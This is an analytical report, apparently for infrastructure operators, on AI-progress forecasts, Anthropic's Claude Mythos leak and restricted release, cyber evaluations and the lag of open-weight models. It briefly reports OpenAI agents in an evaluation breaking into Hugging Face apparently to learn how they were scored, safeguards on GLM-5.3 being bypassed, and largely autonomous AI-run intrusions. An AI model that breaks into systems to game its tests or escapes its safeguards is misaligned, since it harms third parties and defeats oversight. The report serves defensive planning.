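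In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

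Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. That explanation is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's result surprised some specialists, though not Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

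An operator can use METR's finding as a reason to test a plan against a shorter doubling time than the current one, but should not halve the doubling times in the previous section. The estimates from 2026 already include many of the faster models, so halving them would count part of the acceleration twice.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%, and by August 2026 the group's estimate was 70–90%.

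Its forecasts moved too, including those for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward again, to November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070.

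METR's assessment of Anthropic then caused a much larger revision within five days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

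They estimated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They responded partly by discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's number. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

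Those results are not all separate evidence, because some are not independent of METR's estimate and the filtered model depends on it directly. The filter also keeps the assumptions of a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. A large revision was reasonable after such a surprise, but much of the reason for the revision disappears if the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 2.

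### Ramez Naam's objection

Naam argues that the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong measurements, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer and real work is messier. He compared the 80% horizons predicted from trend lines with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents, and calculated how many times longer the predictions were.

| What Naam compared with the companies' data | OpenAI | Google |
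|---|---|---|
| METR-style estimate for the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR-style estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

In the last row, dividing the predicted horizon of 26.7 hours by the ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The first row is the fairest test because it compares like with like. Roughly a factor of four in the last row comes from comparing a company's results with a more capable model.

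Figures from OpenAI allow a partial check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's usual curve, where the 50% horizon is five times the 80% one, a model with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 29% of three-hour tasks. So success seems to fall more slowly with task length at OpenAI than in METR's tests, and at a 50% success standard the gap would shrink from 33 times to around 15. That is still a very large gap, and it supports Naam's main point.

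Naam answers three criticisms. One is that he converted general capability scores into METR-style horizons, so the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a measurement. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

The remaining criticism is that staff sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which could matter a good deal at an 80% standard. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that alone would shorten the measured horizon about fivefold, which is not enough to explain a 33-fold gap.

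Forecasts depend more on how the gap changes than on its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a given ability by 18 months at METR's latest doubling time and by 24 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend lines implied. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecasts. However, four months is a short period, and staff may have delegated different kinds of work as the agents improved. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks.

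In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were finishing fewer than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true because the goal did not specify a success rate. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be just as hard to score without one.

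Naam's data cover research, where staff give the model whatever tasks they need done. But an attacker can try thousands of targets and focus on the ones that suit the model, so a low success rate on messy office work doesn't imply an equally low rate for hacking.

### Warnings about attacks

Forecasts of attacks are harder to score than forecasts of test results. Victims and attackers both keep quiet, nobody has a full count, and the warnings often lack the details needed to judge whether they came true.

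In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more careful forecast than most of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. It said AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. That has happened, for example in the break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies.

The centre also thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part. That forecast was probably **not borne out**. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. No criminal or government was behind it, so someone who counts only deliberate attacks could still defend the forecast. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a roughly 25–35% chance, so one such event doesn't prove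 the centre's judgement was unreasonable.

Another statement, that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, cannot be tested. The phrase means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, so the forecast would be about equally accurate whether or not the systems became more vulnerable. There is also no agreed measure of how vulnerable a country's critical systems are.

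A March 2026 warning that large cyberattacks were much more likely that year is also **untestable**, though the campaigns the FBI described in December are consistent with it. Scoring the warning would require knowing what counted as large, how many such attacks to expect in an ordinary year, and how big an increase "much more likely" meant.

The claim in April 2026 that open models would match Mythos in "weeks or months" combines two forecasts. The "weeks" forecast was probably **not borne out**, because open-weight models usually lag by three to 12 months. The "months" forecast is **untestable** as worded, because it has no end date and doesn't name a test on which the models had to match. The difference matters to an operator. If attackers need three months to make use of a model, a six-month project finishes two months late with a one-month lag and eight months early with an 11-month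 lag.

### Planning with forecasts that keep moving

A useful forecast names a test, a date and a probability. A water utility could write, "There is a 60% chance that by 30 June 2027 an open-weight model will complete AISI's Cooling Tower simulation at least once in ten attempts." The 60% is only an illustration. On 1 July the utility could check the result and calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.16 if the event occurred and 0.36 if it didn't. Superforecasters' good record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI benchmarks, but after a few dozen forecasts like this one, the utility would know whose probabilities to trust on this subject.

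A forecast's range matters more than its median for slow projects. Suppose a utility used Lifland's forecast for an automated coder as a stand-in for the arrival of an AI ability it feared. A two-year replacement of pump controllers that began in December 2026 would finish 13 months before his August median of January 2030, but 18 months after his 10th percentile of June 2027. If a successful attack could cut off a town's water, a one-in-ten chance of being at least 18 months late is a good reason to install a temporary protection first.

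Forecasts also need revising more often than most organisations review their risks. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026, so an annual plan that a utility based on it in January would have been badly out of date by the summer. All of that year's revisions were towards earlier dates. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be earlier too should make the change now, because a good estimate already includes every correction its author expects to make. Planners can adjust a borrowed forecast in the same way, and can choose events, such as a new AISI range result, that trigger a review before the annual meeting.

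## The leak and limited release of Claude Mythos, March to May 2026

Within two months in spring 2026 there was a leak, a product announcement, a case of unauthorised access and a series of official warnings, nearly all about one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An operator that reviews its plans whenever something important happens would have had to do so repeatedly.

The leak happened because Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public unless somebody marked them private, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. One was a draft post about a new model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the find in Fortune on 26 March. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give defenders access first. The company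 confirmed that the model existed and that early customers were testing it, and blamed human error for the exposure.

By the end of March, Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that on 31 March the company made another mistake and exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, cites this second leak as a reason to expect advanced models to spread. But Claude Code is only the program that connects a developer to a model, and its 512,000 lines of code do not include the model itself.

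Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 12 days after the first leak, and said it had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access.

OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained further for security work and that refuses fewer requests. A week later, Bloomberg reported that a few people had been using Mythos without permission since the day of the announcement. On 22 May Anthropic published the first results from Glasswing.

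### What the model could do

Anthropic's most striking figures are about exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. They gave each model vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and had it try to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

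In another test, the models attacked about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from one to five. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at level three. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

The gap is much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Both comparisons can be right, because an exploit takes several steps and every one has to work. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35%, nearly 60 times as many.

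The same arithmetic may explain why people who used these models found them less remarkable than the headlines suggested. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber told Axios (*New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*) that the models were not radically more capable than earlier ones, but worked faster and on a larger scale, and turned more flaws into working exploits. Cisco, which tested both, found that they could link several vulnerabilities into one attack, but its security chief said they worked best alongside experienced testers.

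Experience seems to have mattered less at Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000, which is cheap compared with expert labour. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system, and several dozen other findings.

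Outside testers confirmed that the model was better than earlier ones, though the margin varied by test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network and solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. The model also scored over 85% on the easier "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. That comparison is weak evidence that the models are equally capable, because the older models' scores were already so high that a better model had little room to improve on them.

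In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details anyone would need to check. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Still, Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, and claimed an advantage only in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. Schneier's objection does not apply to the exploit results, which matter more to an operator worried about attacks.

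Anthropic partly answered the complaint about secrecy by publishing hashes for flaws it could not yet describe safely. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, in this case a description of a flaw, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April and did not invent the flaw afterwards. The hashes don't show how Mythos compares with other models.

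The model also overrated the severity of many flaws it found. In the update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The May sample is almost nine times as large, so it is the better guide to how accurately the model rates severity.

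### What officials asked organisations to do

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for another meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Neither Bloomberg's article nor Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) mentions a deadline. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with Canadian banks that Friday.

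Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic instead said it first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and in May it said no company had good enough ones. A bank estimating how long it had to prepare would have reached different answers from the two accounts, because Hassett's made the release depend on officials rather than on engineering.

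On 15 April, the British ministers responsible for technology and security published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to every business. They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting. They also asked companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software, to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice, and to sign up for its free warnings of possible attacks. The ministers told businesses to plan for AI abilities to increase rapidly over the next year.

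Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, sent a shorter letter to operators of essential services. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) told them to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate action under their existing legal duties. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models, while the ministers had called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence. Both letters were summarising the same AISI tests, and the difference in wording could have left operators who received both unsure how serious the risk was.

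In May the White House discussed checking new models before their release. Officials were considering an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials that would design the process, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to be able to block them. On 6 May Hassett described a stricter process, comparing it to drug approval, in which a company cannot sell a drug until regulators accept that it is safe (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Only the stricter version would give defenders more time, because without the power to block a model, the government would leave the release date to the developer.

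| Date | Who asked | What they asked for | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Large banks to understand the risk and take precautions | No date reported |
| 15 April | British ministers | Businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified and sign up for warnings | Next board meeting for the discussion, no date for the rest |
| 21 April | Ofcom | Essential services to assess and reduce risks from frontier AI | No date, but Ofcom would check on progress |
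| 4–6 May | White House, in talks | Developers might have to submit new models for review | No order yet |

Nobody set a deadline for any particular protection. The ministers said that AI attacks called for the same steps as ordinary ones, so most of what they wanted was already overdue. Asking for a board discussion at the next meeting was sensible, because it is quick and anyone can check whether it happened. But a water company could have complied with both British letters without working out which of its protections would take longer than a year.

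### How much the leak added

Outsiders learned from the leak that the model existed 12 days early, but the draft had no test results that a utility could have used to work out which of its systems were in danger. Customers were already testing the model, so its hacking ability existed whether or not the public knew. An operator who believed the draft gained 12 days, about a fifth of the two months a water utility might need to isolate its remote access, which was worth doing even without the leak.

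The headlines made the evidence look stronger than it was. The leak, the private warnings and the announcement all came from Anthropic's assessment of one model. The bank meeting was a reaction to the same model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Someone who followed all four events knew little more about AI hacking ability than someone who had read only the announcement. The officials may have seen private evidence, because Anthropic had been talking to them before the launch, but outsiders could not evaluate it.

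AISI's tests added evidence about what AI could do, since a separate team ran them on its own tasks. The two British letters relied on those tests and added no further evidence. The vetting talks are not purely a response to Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that part of the plan, a framework for testing AI before governments use it, was being developed before Mythos came out.

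The ministers also mentioned OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber as a sign that the change was not confined to one company. They were right, but GPT-5.4-Cyber is weak evidence. OpenAI had taken an existing model, made it less likely to refuse security work and trained it to do more of it, including analysing programs without their source code. GPT-5.5 is much stronger evidence because it did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest short hacking tasks that spring.

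### Who got the head start

A limited release gives defenders time only if the right defenders get access. Starting with big software companies makes sense, because one fix to an operating system can protect everyone who installs it. The developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, because it gave the industry time to prepare. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

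Companies that protect physical infrastructure did not appear to have a strong presence in the rollout, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), though some were already asking for access. IAPS found no sign of Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make the control equipment in power grids and water plants, but Anthropic had not published the full list of participants. Leaving out these manufacturers probably mattered more than leaving out the utilities, because a water company that found a flaw in a pump controller would still have to wait for the manufacturer to write the patch.

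In *Former national cyber director* (2026), Walden, a former acting head of US cyber policy, pointed out that under-resourced state and local agencies run many water and power systems and are less able than large companies to upgrade them. These agencies would normally turn to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for help, but it had lost more than a third of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was using it. CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House had still not set clear rules for how to use it.

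On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. Those sectors started eight weeks behind the software companies, and the new members still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

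OpenAI disagreed with choosing a short list, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It opened its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove their identity and their work in security. The difference was smaller in practice, because most of them got existing models with fewer refusals, while GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

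A longer access list means more people can let an outsider in. Suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing it to an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. With four times as many people, it is 86%. Anthropic's expansion in June roughly quadrupled Glasswing, from about 50 organisations to about 200. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a developer cannot keep adding defenders and expect the list to stay secure. On 6 October Anthropic nevertheless moved closer to OpenAI's approach, replacing invitations with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

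### How long the head start lasted

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, so there was no head start against this group. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that knowledge came from data stolen earlier from Mercor, an AI training company.

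Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The intruders reportedly did not use the model for attacks. They also had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found them. The episode shows that a determined group could have got in, which is a good reason not to count on the restriction. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but the forum's access doesn't establish that, and there was no evidence that China had done so.

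OpenAI caught up on at least one test within weeks. In mid-April Goldstein repeated an estimate that it was about six months behind, but by May its GPT-5.5-Cyber had also completed AISI's simulated company attack in its best attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. This did not necessarily end the defenders' lead, because a model helps attackers only when they can use it.

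The lead over the general public was also short. On 2 June Anthropic still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model that passes risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The date, 9 June, comes from mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. Within days the US government effectively banned Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, through export controls. If the date is right, the software companies had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before the public got a related model, and the water and power companies had one week at most. After that, their lead depended on Fable 5's safeguards and on a government ban that Anthropic had not planned.

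The last limit is the arrival of comparable models without safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April that open-source and Chinese developers would match Mythos's hacking abilities in six to 12 months. In June Anthropic again gave six to 12 months, but for "many other AI companies". The first estimate runs from October 2026 to April 2027 and the second from December 2026 to June 2027, so planners need to record the date of each forecast as well as the number of months.

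If the April estimate was right and attackers need three months to make use of a model, a utility that started work on 7 April would have nine to 15 months. That is more than enough time to isolate its remote access, but a 24-month replacement of its control equipment would finish nine to 15 months late. Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unpatched in late May, more than six weeks into the head start.

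## How soon attackers get these abilities: open models and recorded attacks

Keeping a model like Mythos closed gives defenders time only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. For attackers who have no other access to such a model, D is the open-weight lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a frontier model's abilities. Testers can measure that lag fairly well. It is harder to measure how long attackers then take to use the model, because the evidence comes from records of real attacks, which are few and hard to compare.

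### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI used 70 narrow tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst with little security training and some meant for specialists with ten years' experience. It also used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

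| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On the ranges, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not led the field in hacking, so its lag there was longer than the headline figure. But GLM-5.2 matters more, because attackers can choose the best open model.

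AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, but its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so a utility that planned around general benchmarks would have expected two extra months to prepare.

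The lag is even shorter for finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but extra attempts help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes gets right.

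### Open models catch up with Mythos

Developers released three stronger open-weight models between July and November 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choice, which the best models achieved on 20 of the flaws on average and K3 achieved on none.

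But K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, and one success is enough against an undefended network. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security firm Irregular, describes a similar change on another set of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on that set at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too. Irregular thinks the best closed models are still ahead mainly because they are more reliable over long operations, rather than because they know more about security.

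Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by early September anyone could download the weights. Later that month Anthropic's researchers concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had reached the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

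*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time. In a separate test of 100 open-source targets, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

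Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of a rival's open model. But its finding meant that its own restricted model had lost much of its lead, which a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate. CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Open models therefore lagged Mythos Preview by about five months in building exploits, less than the six to 12 months that Anthropic's chief executive forecast in April. The evidence is weaker for longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model.

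If attackers need three months to make use of the model, a utility that started work on 7 April had eight months to finish, until early December. If it isolated its remote access in two months, it would finish six months early, but a 24-month replacement of its control equipment would finish 16 months late.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model kept about five-sixths of its gain over the previous one.

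AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the reduced model matched a closed one from June on three new ranges, which have stronger security measures than the old ones. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was again about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Removing material from training may still be worthwhile because it makes misuse harder, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on what Moonshot left out.

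### Why the next lag could be different

AISI's July study found that an open model from June matched a closed one from February. As AISI said at the time, the study could not show how long open models would take to match the big jump of April. They took about five months to match it on exploits, which is within the range AISI had measured, but a few similar results don't establish a general rule.

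Only a handful of companies publish models this good, so one company's decisions can change the lag. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, according to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's AI service. In July K3 was far behind the best American models, but about three months later an improved version matched an American model from June. Because K3's weights were public, another developer with enough computing power could also have trained it further. Anyone watching only for entirely new models could therefore miss a large gain in hacking ability.

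The lag could also be longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation might explain K3's weak results. A model trained on a closed model's answers would learn little about hacking if those answers were refusals. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, but the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, better refusals by closed models would slow down their imitators as well as their users. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such limit was temporary.

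General benchmarks show no steady trend in the lag between open and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the day an open model's weights with the same score became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, but 175 for Amazon's Ergo less than a month later, so the lag depends heavily on which company releases the next open model. These figures don't measure hacking ability, and developers may have had private models with the same scores earlier.

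A stated lag also needs a date. In Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Estimates of D should use the lag at release, which is when attackers get the ability.

The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every 4.7 months, open models five months behind can handle tasks about half as long. But the length of task that these open models, which anyone can download, can handle also doubles every 4.7 months. A utility that kept the same defences from year to year would therefore face much more capable attackers.

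### Attacks with people behind them

An attacker needs more than a model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a test of 18 American and Chinese models against a realistic company network. The firm, a contractor that sells cyber services, judged the models by the network's logs rather than by what they reported doing. Seventeen got into the network, but only one completed every stage of the attack. Booz Allen also stresses that the software that gives a model tools and memory can greatly increase what the model achieves.

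A, the time attackers need, also depends on their skill. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups have the most to gain. These groups know enough to spot a model's mistakes but previously lacked the staff to work quickly on many targets. Less skilled criminals often cannot tell when a model has given them faulty code. A may therefore be a few weeks for one group and much longer for another using the same model.

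The most detailed public claim about how much AI did in an attack came from Anthropic in November 2025. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports the company's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against 30 organisations that September, including financial firms and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said that about 80–90% of the work was done without direct human control.

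That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of steps, hours or commands. If it is a share of hours, and people's time is the limit, one person could run five times as many attacks when AI does 80% of the work and ten times as many when it does 90%. Choosing targets might take a person little time and still matter most. Booz Allen later described the campaign as carried out "almost entirely by AI", a stronger claim than Anthropic's estimate. CSIS treats the campaign as one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and thinks the Mexican break-ins, which one person directed throughout, are more typical.

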